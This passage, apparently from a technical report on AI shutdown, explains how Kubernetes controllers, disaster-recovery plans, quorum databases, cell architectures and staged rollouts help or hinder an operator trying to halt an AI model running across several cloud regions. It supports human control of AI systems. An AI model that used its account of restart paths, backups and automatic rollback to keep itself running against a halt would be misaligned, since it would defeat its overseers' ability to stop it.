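A team that controls every layer can use the control loop to halt the workload. For a service like the example, the team sets the total number of replicas to zero in the highest layer. The change passes down to set each Deployment's replica count to zero, and the controllers delete the replicas.

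Leaving the controllers running at this stage is better than switching them off, because a controller with a target of zero will also delete any stray copy that appears later. If a machine that had lost contact comes back with its replica still running, the kubelet receives the order to delete that replica. If someone switches off a controller with its target still at 300, it will restart the service when anyone turns it back on.

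Kubernetes has a "suspend" setting for batch jobs, including training runs managed as batch jobs. Turning it on ends the job's pods and prevents new ones from being created until somebody turns it off. Programs receive a warning and a short period to save their work, so the team should decide beforehand whether it wants a last checkpoint. *KEP-2232*, the Kubernetes design document for the feature, compares suspension to reducing the number of parallel copies to zero. Queueing software can use the same setting to control when jobs start, and it might resume a suspended job as soon as machines are free, so the team has to remove the job from the queue before suspending it.

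People can also restart a killed program. During Beam's training, two engineers were always on call, and an alert went out if the run did not recover in the expected time. If someone suspended such a run without telling the engineers, one of them would probably restart it.

Blocking new pods guards against restart mechanisms the team has overlooked. An administrator can do this by setting a pod quota of zero in the workload's namespace. Existing pods keep running, and the quota doesn't stop a copy from being created in another namespace.

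Another option is to mark machines as closed to new work, but a pod whose record names a particular machine bypasses the scheduler and can still start there, according to the Kubernetes documentation. A stricter mark also removes running pods, except those whose records contain an exemption. Machines that an autoscaler adds later may have neither mark, so the team should disable the autoscaler before relying on the marks.

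The team then has to check that the number of copies stays at zero for longer than the slowest loop takes to act. In the example, the kubelet may wait five minutes between restarts, the repository tool checks every five minutes, and Kubernetes takes about six minutes to replace a copy on a silent machine. A half-hour check would cover all of these, but not the slower replacement of copies in a zone that has partly gone silent. It would also miss a scheduled task that starts the program once a week, so the team needs to search the stored records for such tasks.

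## Spare capacity and disaster recovery: how fast a lost site is replaced

If all of East goes offline, whether and how fast the service recovers depends on what its owners have prepared in Central and West. A disaster recovery plan lists what they keep ready elsewhere, what they would start after a disaster and who may give the order. Anyone who wants to halt the workload can use the plan to estimate how soon it might be back.

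### Two recovery targets

The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest interruption a recovery plan allows. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the most recent data, measured in time, that the plan accepts losing. Some loss is usual because the copy in another region is often a little out of date. The timeline below follows a service that runs only in East and copies its data to Central every four hours:

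```
12:00  the latest copy of the data reaches Central
14:00  East goes dark
14:20  staff decide to move the service to Central
15:30  the service is running in Central
```

The owners lost two hours of data, from 12:00 to 14:00, and users went without the service for 90 minutes. The data loss would have been within an RPO of four hours, and the outage within an RTO of two hours.

For a halt, the recovery time objective (RTO) is usually more important than the recovery point objective (RPO). If an operator needs three hours to halt the workload in every region and the RTO is one hour, the service may be back in one region before she has finished in another. The RPO matters for workloads with saved state, such as a training run or an agent with a long log. With an RPO of a few seconds, a copy in another region can resume almost where the old one stopped. Both numbers are only targets, though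 the law limits recovery time in some industries.

### Four ways to prepare a second region

AWS's *REL13-BP02 Use defined recovery strategies to meet the recovery objectives* describes four strategies, here with the cheapest first:

| Strategy | Kept ready in the second region | Still to do after a disaster | RPO | RTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup and restore | Stored copies of data and programs | Create the servers, restore the data | Hours | 24 hours or less |
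| Pilot light | Live databases, with servers off or not yet created | Start the servers, add more | Minutes | Tens of minutes |
| Warm standby | A small working copy of the whole service | Add capacity | Seconds | Minutes |
| Active in several regions | The full service, already handling users | Move traffic | Near zero | Potentially zero |

The figures are rough. AWS's *Defining your DR strategy*, for instance, gives an RPO of tens of minutes for a pilot light.

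With backup and restore, cutting the power in East stops every running copy. Central still has the files, and often a machine-readable description of the servers and networks that software can use to rebuild the whole service. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* says that AWS's backup service does not restore data automatically, but that customers can write a program that does so on a schedule or after every backup. An operator trying to halt the workload would have to look for such programs.

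She would also have to secure the backups. By default, deleting a file from S3, AWS's main storage service, does not delete the replicated copy in the other region, so deleting the weights in East may have no effect in Central. AWS also offers backups in a separate account, which protect against a disloyal employee or a thief with access to the main one. An operator with credentials only for the main account could not reach those backups either.

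In a pilot light setup, no model runs in Central, but the databases are live and the servers may only need to be switched on. The operator should delete those servers, or revoke the right to start them, before she stops East. AWS recommends a separate account for each region in this setup too, so she may need two sets of credentials.

A warm standby is a copy of the service that is already running. If Central has one with 60 replicas, they keep answering requests after East goes offline, and the service then adds more. Cloud providers set quotas, which limit how much a customer can rent in a region, and AWS advises customers to make sure theirs are high enough for the full service. A provider could prevent the expansion by lowering the quota to 60 machines, but the 60 replicas would keep running.

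Some owners run a full-size standby that receives no user traffic, which AWS calls a hot standby. An investigator who searched for copies by following user traffic would miss it.

The 900-replica service uses the fourth strategy. AWS writes that there is "no such thing as failover" under this strategy, because the other regions are already running the workload.

In the first three strategies, a person often has to start the recovery. AWS warns that a false alarm can cause downtime and data loss, so many customers automate the steps but leave the decision to staff. This helps an operator who can tell those staff about the halt, because they will otherwise see an outage and follow the plan.

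The written plan is also the best available list of what to stop, since it should cover every step of moving the service out and back. It has to be current, because some organizations swap their main and recovery regions every few months. AWS customers can delete resources in many accounts and regions with a single operation, just as they can create them.

### Static stability and its cost

Starting replacement machines after a disaster takes time and can fail. AWS's *Zonal services* explains that automatic scaling copes well with demand that changes over minutes to tens of minutes, but when a whole zone disappears, the remaining machines may be overloaded before new ones are ready. Every launch also depends on the control plane, and a new machine may have to download its settings, obtain credentials and register with other systems before it can do useful work.

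AWS therefore recommends static stability, a design that keeps working through a failure without having to change or launch anything. The owners simply run the spare copies all the time. If a workload with peak load P runs on n equal sites and one site may fail, the other n − 1 must be able to carry the whole load:

capacity per site = P / (n − 1)

total capacity = P × n / (n − 1)

extra capacity = 1 / (n − 1)

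For a peak load of 600 replicas, this gives:

| Sites | Replicas per site | Total | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 1,200 | 100% |
| 3 | 300 | 900 | 50% |
| 4 | 200 | 800 | 33% |
| 5 | 150 | 750 | 25% |

AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* gives the same figure of 50% extra capacity for the company's own services, which typically use three zones. Each zone normally runs at 66% of its load-tested capacity.

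The example's owners are on the three-site row, with regions as the sites. To survive only the loss of a zone, they would have needed 675 replicas, with 75 in each of nine zones (n = 9). Protection against losing a region requires another 225. To survive the loss of two regions, they would need 600 replicas in each region, or 1,800 in all.

The share of spare capacity needed falls as the number of sites rises, so owners have a financial reason to spread a workload across more sites, at least until the fixed costs of each new site outweigh the saving. An operator trying to halt the workload then has more sites to reach.

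Static stability also makes several ways of preventing a restart irrelevant. AWS writes that when a zone fails, "the service does nothing", because the other machines were already running. If East fails in the example, measures against new launches don't affect the other 600 replicas, and the operator has to stop each of them. The service probably also has restart controllers that will try to replace East's 300 replicas, but users don't depend on their success.

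User complaints are a poor guide to how far a halt has progressed, because the operator could stop all the spare replicas before any user noticed.

On November 11, 2026, a fault in AWS's Tokyo region caused customers trouble launching machines for three hours, mainly in one zone, according to AWS's *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026). For almost three hours more, new machines and those with changed network settings had connection problems. Machines that were already running, and that nobody modified, were unaffected. But AWS's data on the health of machines in the affected zone was late or missing, and the company told customers to rely on their own measurements. An operator halting a workload there that day could not have used AWS's health data to confirm which machines had stopped.

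### Sharing the spare capacity

Uber used to run the two-site version of this design. Each of its two regions could handle all of the company's traffic, so average processor use was only about 20%. In *Uber's Failover Architecture*, Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues (2026) examined four years of records and found that the company rarely needed all the spare capacity. Failovers that moved more than half of Uber's cities at a busy time totaled fewer than 20 hours a year on average.

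Uber now runs less important programs on the spare machines and evicts them if a region fails at a busy time. Critical services expand into the space within seconds. Internal tools may be down for up to an hour, until the software moves them to other machines. The software first takes over clusters that normally do batch work, such as analytics and machine learning training, and then adds machines rented from cloud providers if those are not enough. Test programs stay off until the failed region recovers. The design cuts the capacity Uber needs from 2 times the normal load to 1.3 times, and it has already let Uber remove more than one million of about four million processor cores.

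If a company ran the example's model as a critical service under such a scheme, the number of idle machines in Central would understate the capacity available to the model. If East were shut down at a busy time, software in Central would evict other programs and give their machines to the model. If the company had instead put the model in the lowest class, the same shutdown would also turn off Central's copies. The shutdown would still not be a halt, because those copies would return automatically once East recovered.

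During a failover at a busy time, Uber's software locks every service not classed as critical to prevent changes. An operator who tried to scale one of those services to zero then might have to override the lock first.

### How soon an AI model could return

Suppose now that the operator has stopped all 900 replicas and somebody tries to start the model again in a region where no copy runs. The time this takes has three parts:

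return time ≈ wait for accelerators + copying the weights + loading the weights

Accelerators are GPUs and other chips that run AI models. Copying time is the size of the weights in bits divided by the network speed in bits per second. A model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, takes up one terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits:

8 × 10¹² bits / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

| Network speed | Time to copy 1 TB |
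|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes 20 seconds |
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds |

The machine then has to load the weights from storage into its accelerators' memory. Assuming this takes ten minutes, as in the earlier restart example, the first replica is running about 23 minutes after somebody finds a machine for it. Well-prepared software could be faster.

Copying to more replicas need not take much longer, because only one copy has to cross the same 10 Gbit/s link. The machines can then share it over the faster network inside the data center. If each of 300 replicas fetched its own copy over the link, the copying would take almost three days.

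A region usually holds its own copy of the weights already, so restarting the model there requires no copying. If an operator removed the weights from one region, she would delay the restart by only about 13 minutes, as long as the person restarting the model could fetch them from somewhere else. To delay it substantially, she would have to block access to every copy.

Waiting for accelerators can take much longer than either of the other steps. Bansal and colleagues rejected the idea of renting machines only when a region failed, because Uber would need several hundred thousand to a million processor cores within minutes. No large cloud provider can guarantee that, and raising a quota often takes several days. Accelerators are probably harder to find than those ordinary processors. Justin Copie, who runs a company that sells AWS services, says in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit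 By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) that people don't realize how scarce capacity for running AI models is.

This scarcity makes it harder to start many copies than to start one. If each replica fills one machine with eight GPUs, replacing East's 300 replicas takes 2,400 GPUs, which could be impossible to get at short notice unless the owners have reserved them or can evict other work. Starting one replica takes only eight. A halt requires that no copies run, so a shortage offers little protection even if it keeps the service from returning at full size.

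The machines the operator has just emptied are also an obvious place to restart the model. If the owners pay for a capacity reservation, AWS keeps those machines available to them. The operator should cancel the reservation so that other customers may take the machines.

### The drone strikes of March 2026

On March 1, 2026, early in the US and Israeli war with Iran, a drone struck an AWS data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Stack reported that the attacks appeared to be the first on a large cloud provider's buildings. The fire department turned off the power, including the backup generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to restore it. The outage affected software in the region's other two zones much as an official order to shut down one zone would have.

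AWS reported that customers who ran their programs redundantly across zones were not affected. S3 kept working normally, and AWS moved traffic away from the damaged zone for most of its services within about two hours. Customers could still launch machines in the other two zones, but many of them needed replacements at the same time, and AWS warned of longer waits and suggested trying other types of machine. Customers also had trouble attaching network addresses to new machines for hours.

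About 17 hours after the first strike, a second zone lost power. Nobody could then launch a machine anywhere in the region, even in the undamaged third zone, although AWS expected the machines already running there to continue. Many reads and writes failed on S3, which AWS designed to survive the loss of one zone, and on DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. AWS's management website and command-line tools also stopped working properly.

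In Bahrain, a drone strike near another AWS facility damaged one zone, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) also reported. By March 3, w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026) reported at least 25 disrupted services and 34 degraded ones.

A workload spread evenly across the UAE's three zones would have lost two-thirds of its replicas. The rest could have kept running, but nobody could have added more. The owners also could not easily have deleted the remaining replicas while the management tools were failing. An operator who cut the power to two of the three zones before deleting the replicas might have the same difficulty deleting those in the third.

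AWS told customers to move to other regions on March 2, as soon as it confirmed the loss of the second zone. It first suggested Europe, and later the US and Asia-Pacific too. The Dubai ride-hailing company Careem moved its operations to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. Its services were fully working by March 3, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. The recovery took roughly the 24 hours that AWS allows for backup and restore. A halt order covering only sites in the UAE would probably have had the same result, unless it also forbade owners to start the workload abroad.

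Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that many banks, hospitals and government agencies must keep their data inside the country. These customers could not move elsewhere and had to wait for AWS to repair its local sites. Such rules make a workload easier to halt, because every copy is within reach of one government.

In April, a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region became unavailable. At the end of that month, AWS described the UAE region, where two zones had also been damaged, as unable to support customers reliably, even though some workloads there were still running normally. The loss of most zones in a region therefore does not prove that a workload there has stopped.

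Redundancy between zones worked as AWS had designed it to when one zone failed, but failed when two did. Customers with copies or backups in another region could recover in either case. In September, AWS concluded that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone to fail. It also reported that most customers had resumed operations in other regions.

The strikes caused fire and water damage, which made it much harder to restart anything in the buildings than after a deliberate halt that cuts the power but leaves the disks intact.

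### When recovery plans fail

A recovery plan that looks complete can still fail when staff use it. AWS and Uber both describe typical causes, though neither gives a failure rate. AWS lists having no plan, improvising one during the disaster, and depending on the control plane for recovery. In the UAE, anyone who had planned to launch replacements in the third zone ran into this last problem once the second zone failed.

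Uber had 25 regional failovers in 2020 and 13 in 2023, but despite this practice, its critical services sometimes failed because a minor program they relied on had stopped. In one week of 2025, Uber's programs sent each other about 62 trillion requests, roughly half of them from a more important program to a less important one. Some of these dependencies were accidental. Bansal and colleagues report that engineers have fixed more than 4,000 unsafe dependencies so that the critical program keeps working if the minor one stops. The engineers also built automatic checks that catch new unsafe dependencies before release.

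A hidden dependency like this could keep a workload down even if an operator stops only part of it. She can't rely on this, because she may not know the dependency exists, and the owners' engineers will try to fix it as soon as the service fails.

The owners may also use the time to move. In Bahrain, AWS began urging customers to leave after the first zone failed in March, and most had left before the second failed in April. An operator who stops one region and waits to see what happens would give the owners a similar warning.

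## Replicated data and majority voting when regions are cut off

A service that must survive the loss of a region must also store its records, including how many replicas should run, in more than one region. These copies can diverge when the regions lose contact.

Suppose the multi-cluster scheduler reads its total, 900, from a database with one copy in East and one in West, and each copy accepts changes on its own. The link between them fails. At 14:00 an operator in East changes the total to zero. At 14:02 an engineer in West, who can see only that East has stopped responding, raises it to 1,000. When the link returns, the total is zero in the East copy and 1,000 in the West copy.

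A consensus protocol prevents this by letting a change take effect only after a majority of the copies, called a quorum, have stored it. The best-known protocol is Leslie Lamport's Paxos, which Google's Spanner database uses. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, which does the same job and is easier to learn. Kubernetes' database, etcd, uses Raft.

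### One election and one write

In Raft, each server keeps a log, a numbered list of changes that all servers apply in the same order. One server, the leader, handles every change, and the others copy its log. The leader also sends them regular heartbeats. Raft divides time into numbered terms, with at most one leader in each.

In a cluster of five servers, A to E, A is the leader in term 4. If A loses power, the other four stop receiving heartbeats. Each waits for a random time, such as 150 to 300 milliseconds, so that they rarely all react at once. C's wait ends first, so C starts term 5, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. A server votes only once per term, and only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as its own. B and D vote for C, which now has three of the five votes and becomes leader.

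An operator then sends C a change that sets the total to zero. C adds it to its log and sends it to the other four servers. Once two of them have stored it, three of the five have it, so C applies the change and confirms it to the operator. C keeps resending the change to any server that has not replied, including A, which will receive it when its power returns.

Once a majority of the five servers has stored the zero, any later candidate needs a vote from at least one of them, because any two majorities share at least one server. That server rejects any candidate whose log is out of date, so no automatic failover can bring back the old total.

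Elections take a little longer between distant regions. etcd's *FAQ* recommends a heartbeat interval close to the round-trip time between machines and an election timeout at least five times as long. With a round trip of 60 milliseconds, the timeout would be at least 300 milliseconds, so disabling only the leader would interrupt writes for a fraction of a second.

### How many data replicas can fail

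For a database with n voting copies, or data replicas:

quorum = floor(n / 2) + 1

failures tolerated = n − quorum

Here "floor" means rounding down to a whole number.

| Data replicas | Quorum | Failures tolerated | Losses that stop writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A fourth data replica adds cost but doesn't let the system survive more failures than three replicas do, so engineers usually choose odd numbers. The etcd documentation advises against more than seven, because every change has to reach more machines, which slows writes.

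### Five data replicas in three regions

A database could have two data replicas in East, two in Central and one in West. Google Cloud's *Instance configurations* lists many Spanner layouts of this kind, including one with two data replicas in Northern Virginia, two in South Carolina and one in Iowa. The Iowa replica is a witness, which votes on changes but does not keep a full copy of the data and cannot become leader.

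| What happens | Largest group still in contact | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| East or Central goes dark | 3 | Continue |
| West goes dark | 4 | Continue |
| East and Central go dark | 1 | Stop |
| West and one other region go dark | 2 | Stop |
| All three keep power but lose contact with one another | 2 | Stop |

Writes therefore continue if one region is lost and stop if any two are lost. If each data replica is in its own zone, losing East and one Central zone that holds a replica also stops writes, because it removes three of the five replicas.

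The number of regions that must be lost to stop writes depends on where the voting replicas are. If East held three of the five, losing East alone would be enough. If five regions held one each, writes would stop only after three regions were lost. An operator therefore needs to know where the voting replicas are, which may not be where the model runs.

When all three regions lose contact with one another, writes stop everywhere even though every machine is on. If only East loses contact, Central and West have three data replicas between them and keep accepting writes, electing a new leader if the old one was in East. An operator in East could then no longer record a total of zero and would have to make the change from Central or West.

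This behavior reflects what engineers call the CAP trade-off, for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. A partition is a break in the network that separates working machines. During one, a database can refuse changes that lack a majority, which keeps its copies consistent, or it can accept them and stay available at the risk that its copies will differ. Reads are less restricted. According to Google Cloud, a nearby copy in Spanner can usually answer a read without the leader if the program accepts data at least 15 seconds old.

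Partial network faults can stop writes even when most servers are working. A post on dotat.at discusses a six-hour outage at Cloudflare, in which a partly failed switch left etcd unable to establish a stable leader.

### What keeps running without a majority

Losing two of the three regions can stop writes in all three, because the database no longer has a quorum. Anything that has to record a change then stops. The database cannot elect a leader, and a scheduler that keeps its records there cannot assign new work. An agent that logs each step there cannot save the next one, though it may keep going if its software ignores the error.

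A model may be able to answer requests without changing any stored record, because its weights are already in the accelerators' memory. If East and Central went offline, West's 300 replicas could keep answering users. Some services also save chat histories or billing records, and users might see errors when those writes fail, but the model would still be loaded and running. A training run could probably continue too, until it needed a replacement machine or had to record a checkpoint in the database.

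Kubernetes behaves similarly within a region. Each cluster has its own etcd database, for which Kubernetes recommends five members. If East's five are split 2-2-1 over its three zones, losing any two zones leaves the cluster without a majority. The control loop can no longer replace lost programs, but the 100 replicas in the remaining zone may keep running. The clusters in Central and West continue as before.

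Without a majority, the operator also cannot stop those 100 replicas the usual way, by setting the Deployment to zero, because that requires a write. Kubernetes' *Troubleshooting Clusters* lists stopping, starting and updating programs among the things nobody can do while the API server is down.

She would have to work on the machines directly. Restarting the kubelet would not help, since Kubernetes' *What Happens After A Node Restart* explains that containers keep running while it restarts. Rebooting the machine stops all its containers, but the kubelet may start them again once it gets the list of programs that belong on the machine from the API server. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* reports that programs stay down after a reboot if the machine cannot reach the control plane. Static pods can still restart, because the kubelet manages them without the control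 plane.

If the cluster has lost only its majority, the API server may still answer reads. Prometheus Operator's *Etcd Insufficient Members* describes the Kubernetes API as effectively read-only in this case. A rebooted machine might then read its list of assigned pods and start the model again, so the operator should disconnect the machine before rebooting it. Disconnecting a machine normally risks creating an extra copy elsewhere, but a cluster without a majority cannot schedule one.

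Disabling most of the etcd servers might not stop writes in AWS's largest AI clusters, which can have up to 100,000 machines and 800,000 NVIDIA GPUs. Jeedigunta, Kulkarni and Tripathi explain in *Under the hood* that AWS replaced Raft in these clusters with an internal system called journal, which copies changes across several zones. The etcd servers therefore no longer need a majority of their own. An outsider trying to stop writes would have to disable journal itself, which AWS runs.

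### Databases that accept changes in every region

Some databases are designed to stay available during a partition. AWS's *How DynamoDB global tables work* describes the default mode for a DynamoDB table with copies in several regions, in which each region accepts changes and sends them to the others afterward, typically within a second. If two regions change the same item at the same time, DynamoDB keeps the change with the latest timestamp, a rule known as "last writer wins".

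With such a table, the third region would still accept writes after the other two were lost, so stopping all writes would require all three to be down. Cutting the links between the regions would leave three working copies whose contents gradually diverge.

The rule can also undo a halt. In the example of the broken link, the operator set the total to zero at 14:00 and the engineer set it to 1,000 at 14:02. If the table resolved the conflict by timestamp, it would keep 1,000, and the scheduler would restart the service. An automatic tool that rewrote the record in West at 14:05 would have the same effect. The operator should therefore check the record again after the regions reconnect and stop any program that might rewrite it.

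DynamoDB customers can also choose strong consistency across regions, which AWS announced with an RPO of zero in *Amazon DynamoDB global tables with multi-Region strong consistency is now generally available* (2025). This mode requires a quorum across regions for each write, according to notes on a company talk in DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Customers cannot change the mode after creating a table, so an operator can find out before a halt how each table will behave.

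### Split brain and fencing

Split brain is a state in which two copies of a program both act as the leader. Majority voting prevents this inside the database. If East loses contact while it has the leader, that leader can reach only two of the five data replicas and cannot complete any change. The replicas in Central and West elect a new leader with a higher term number, and they reject any delayed message from the old leader because its term is out of date.

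The database's votes do not stop the old leader from acting outside the database. A program cut off in East might still be writing files or directing a training run when its replacement starts in Central. Engineers deal with this by fencing, which means forcing the old leader off before a new one acts. They can cut its power remotely or block its access to shared storage. The storage can also check term numbers and reject commands from an earlier term. Some systems instead give the leader a lease, which is permission to act that expires unless the leader renews it.

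Kubernetes applies a similar principle to StatefulSets when it waits for confirmation that a numbered copy has stopped before creating its replacement. A remote power switch installed for fencing can be very useful for halting a workload. But the failover software uses that switch to cut power to the old leader so that a new one can take over, so an operator has to turn off automatic promotion before using the switch.

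### GitHub's 43-second partition

In 2018, a brief network partition had large effects at GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software code. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), engineers were replacing faulty optical equipment at 22:52 UTC when the main East Coast data center lost its connection to the company's East Coast network hub for 43 seconds.

GitHub used a program called Orchestrator to manage failover for its MySQL databases. Copies of Orchestrator ran in the main data center, in a West Coast data center and in a public cloud on the East Coast, and they used Raft to agree on decisions. During the 43-second loss of connection, the copies in the West Coast data center and the public cloud formed a quorum and began moving database leadership west. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications sent their writes to the new leaders there.

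The old databases in the East still held a few seconds of changes that had not reached the West. One of the busiest database clusters had 954 such writes. Raft was used only to choose which site should lead, while MySQL copied the data separately. Each coast now had changes that the other lacked, so engineers could not safely switch back.

The West Coast databases had accepted almost 40 minutes of new writes by the time engineers were working out how to return leadership to the East. GitHub decided to keep those writes and rebuild the East Coast databases from backups and from the West Coast copies. Meanwhile, many applications in the East worked badly because each database call had to cross the country. Leadership was fully back in the East at 11:12 the next morning, and GitHub declared the service healthy at 23:03, after 24 hours and 11 minutes of degraded service, about 2,000 times as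 long as the partition.

Orchestrator had worked as configured. GitHub's first planned change was to stop it from promoting databases in another region. That change would also make a workload easier to halt, because disconnecting one region would no longer shift database leadership to another without a human decision.

The incident is eight years old and involved one company's setup, so it is weak evidence of how often failovers go wrong. It does show that disconnecting a site for a minute is not a harmless test, because the software may move the leadership within that minute and reconnecting the site may not move it back.

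### How writes resume

The database lacks a majority only until enough data replicas are back in contact. If East and Central are offline, restoring either one gives the database three of its five data replicas, and writes resume. The servers then elect a leader automatically, according to etcd's *Understand failures*. That leader also extends every lease stored in the database, so permissions that should have expired during the outage may remain valid. After a power cut, each etcd server reloads its log from disk and rejoins.

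In a Kubernetes cluster, the controllers then resume too and start replacing missing replicas. In AWS's managed Kubernetes service, this might happen without anyone turning a zone back on, because AWS automatically detects and replaces unhealthy control-plane machines.

An administrator can also reset the quorum without waiting for the missing servers. etcd's *Disaster recovery* explains how to build a new cluster on new machines from one snapshot, which is a saved copy of the database. A new identifying token keeps the old servers from joining the new cluster. OKD is a community version of Kubernetes, and its *etcd disaster recovery* describes a script that needs no backup. The script creates a one-member database from the data on one surviving control-plane machine and makes the cluster writable again.

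Cloud providers may do the reset themselves. One type of Spanner database has three replicas in each of two regions. At least two replicas in each region must accept a change, so the loss of either region stops writes. The customer can then switch to a quorum within the surviving region, usually in under a minute. If the customer does nothing, Google Cloud makes the switch automatically, which may take up to 45 minutes because it first checks that the whole region is down.

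An operator who wants to use the database to halt the workload should therefore set the total to zero while a majority is still available. The database will then pass the zero to any region that reconnects. If she breaks the majority first, the last agreed total is still 900, and the service can return to it as soon as somebody restores the majority.

Restoring an older snapshot erases even a recorded zero. If someone rebuilds the database from a copy made that morning, the total is 900 again. The operator should take a new snapshot after the change and block access to the earlier ones, including any on the disks of machines she has switched off.

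## Dividing a cloud into isolated cells

Copies in several regions protect a service against the loss of a site, but they can all fail together if they receive the same faulty update or damaging request. Engineers contain such faults by dividing a service into cells, self-contained copies that each handle a share of its customers or traffic. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship.

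### How a request reaches its cell

Each cell has everything it needs to work alone. In AWS's *Guidance for a Cell-Based Architecture for Amazon EKS*, for example, a cell is one Kubernetes cluster with its own load balancers inside a single zone. Ideally, cells share no data and never call one another, though they may still depend on the same cloud-wide services.

A router in front of the cells takes a key from each request, usually the customer's ID, and looks up or calculates which cell handles it. If k cells have equal numbers of customers and one fails:

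share of customers affected = 1 / k

With 10 cells the share is 10%, and with 100 it is 1%. If the owners of the 900 replicas made each of their nine zones a cell with 100 replicas, a bad update to one cell would affect 11% of customers.

AWS did not design cells to take over from one another. If a cell occupies a single zone and that zone goes offline, the cell's customers lose service unless its owners keep a copy elsewhere. A single-zone cell without a copy is easier to halt than the designs in earlier sections because nothing moves its work. Many cells, however, span several zones and keep running if one goes offline.

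To halt the model completely, the operator still has to stop all nine cells. Each has its own restart controllers, its own copy of the weights and, if the owners follow AWS's advice, its own account and credentials. Disabling the router, like withdrawing the service's DNS name, would only stop users from reaching the model.

### Shuffle sharding

A customer whose requests crash servers can still take down everyone else in the same cell. Shuffle sharding reduces this risk by giving customers different combinations of servers. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* uses the example of a service with eight workers, which could be servers, queues or databases. If engineers divide them into four fixed pairs, one harmful customer can take down the service for a quarter of all customers. If a customer can instead have any two of the eight, the number of possible pairs is

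C(8, 2) = (8 × 7) / 2 = 28

Suppose a customer assigned to workers 1 and 4 crashes both. Only customers with the same pair, about 4% of the total, lose all service. Another 12 pairs include one of the crashed workers, and customers assigned to those pairs can continue on their other worker if their software retries. The remaining 15 pairs are unaffected.

Route 53 assigns each customer's domain to four of 2,048 virtual DNS servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations. No two domains share more than two of the four.

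Shuffle sharding makes switching off machines a poor way to stop one customer. If the operator switches off worker 1, the customer's requests can go to worker 4. If she switches off both, she also cuts off every other customer assigned to that pair and halves the capacity of customers on 12 other pairs. She would do better to find out which workers the customer uses and remove only that customer's work from them.

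### How changes reach the cells

Cells contain a faulty update only if it doesn't reach them all at once. Providers therefore release changes in stages and wait after each one to see whether problems appear. AWS (2021) described its process to the US standards agency NIST by reprinting an article from 2020, when it had 24 regions. After a colleague's review and several rounds of tests, a typical change goes out in five waves:

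| Wave | Where the change goes | Minimum wait afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One region with few requests | 12 hours |
| 2 | One busy region | 2–4 hours |
| 3 | Three regions | 2–4 hours |
| 4 | Up to 12 regions | 2–4 hours |
| 5 | The remaining regions | 2–4 hours |

Each wave starts with a single machine or container in each region or zone, followed by a wait of at least an hour. The change then reaches one zone or cell at a time within each region. Even the shortest waits before the main part of the last wave add up to almost a day:

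5 × 1 hour + 12 hours + 3 × 2 hours = 23 hours

Individual zones and cells add their own waits, and teams usually don't start releases at night or on weekends. In practice, a change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* describes similar stages for Azure, starting with two regions that Microsoft uses for trials. The speed of a rollout depends on the kind of change. In *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) describe a Microsoft service that delivers customers' web traffic from more than 200 sites. New software takes two to three weeks to reach all of them, and security data takes more than 12 hours. Customers' own settings used to take 5 to 10 minutes, but Microsoft slowed them to about 45 minutes after two outages in October 2025. In a follow-up of the same name, Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026)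 reported that this had fallen to about 20 minutes.

Suppose the operator tries to halt the 900-replica service by releasing a change that sets the number of replicas to zero. East is the first wave, Central the second and West the third. With AWS's minimum waits, most of West would receive the change no sooner than 17 hours after the first machine in East:

(1 + 12) + (1 + 2) + 1 = 17 hours

If a shutdown order arrived late on a Friday, the release might not even start until Monday.

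The order of the stages can also be wrong for a halt. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, runs separate copies of one of its services for different groups of customers. Cloudflare's *Code Orange Fail Small complete* explains that free customers get updates first and the most critical groups get them more slowly. A halt sent the same way would reach the most critical customers last.

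### When automatic rollback reverses a stop

A shutdown command deployed as an ordinary release might not get past the first machine. During each release and the wait that follows, AWS's software monitors the service and automatically restores the previous version if it detects a problem. According to AWS, the triggers include failing health checks and a request count that suddenly drops to zero. A stopped replica would meet both conditions, so the software would probably restart it, perhaps before an engineer had responded to the alert.

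Stopping one program can also cause alarms in another. If any of a team's programs in a region raises a serious alarm, the software rolls back all the team's releases in progress there. For example, stopping the model servers might cause errors in the website that calls them, and the rollback would then bring the model back.

A rollback can restore a workload faster than an update can stop it. Some teams update only 5% of their machines at a time but roll back 33% at a time. In a cell with 100 replicas, the update would stop five replicas at a time, and a rollback would restore 33 at a time.

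Even with rollback disabled, the release could remain at its first stage indefinitely. Some waits end only after the service has handled a certain number of requests, such as 100, and a stopped replica handles none. An active alarm also blocks new releases until it clears or a developer overrides the block.

Microsoft uses a system called Gandalf to work out which release caused a failure. *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* explains that Gandalf compares the time and place of each failure with those of recent releases. A fast analysis covers the hour before and the hour after a release reaches each machine, and a slower one generally covers 30 days. If enough machines or customers are affected, Gandalf can have the release stopped. It filters out failures with other causes, such as faulty firmware, but a deliberate stop would fit the pattern of a bad release very closely, because the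 failures would begin on the machines that had just received the change.

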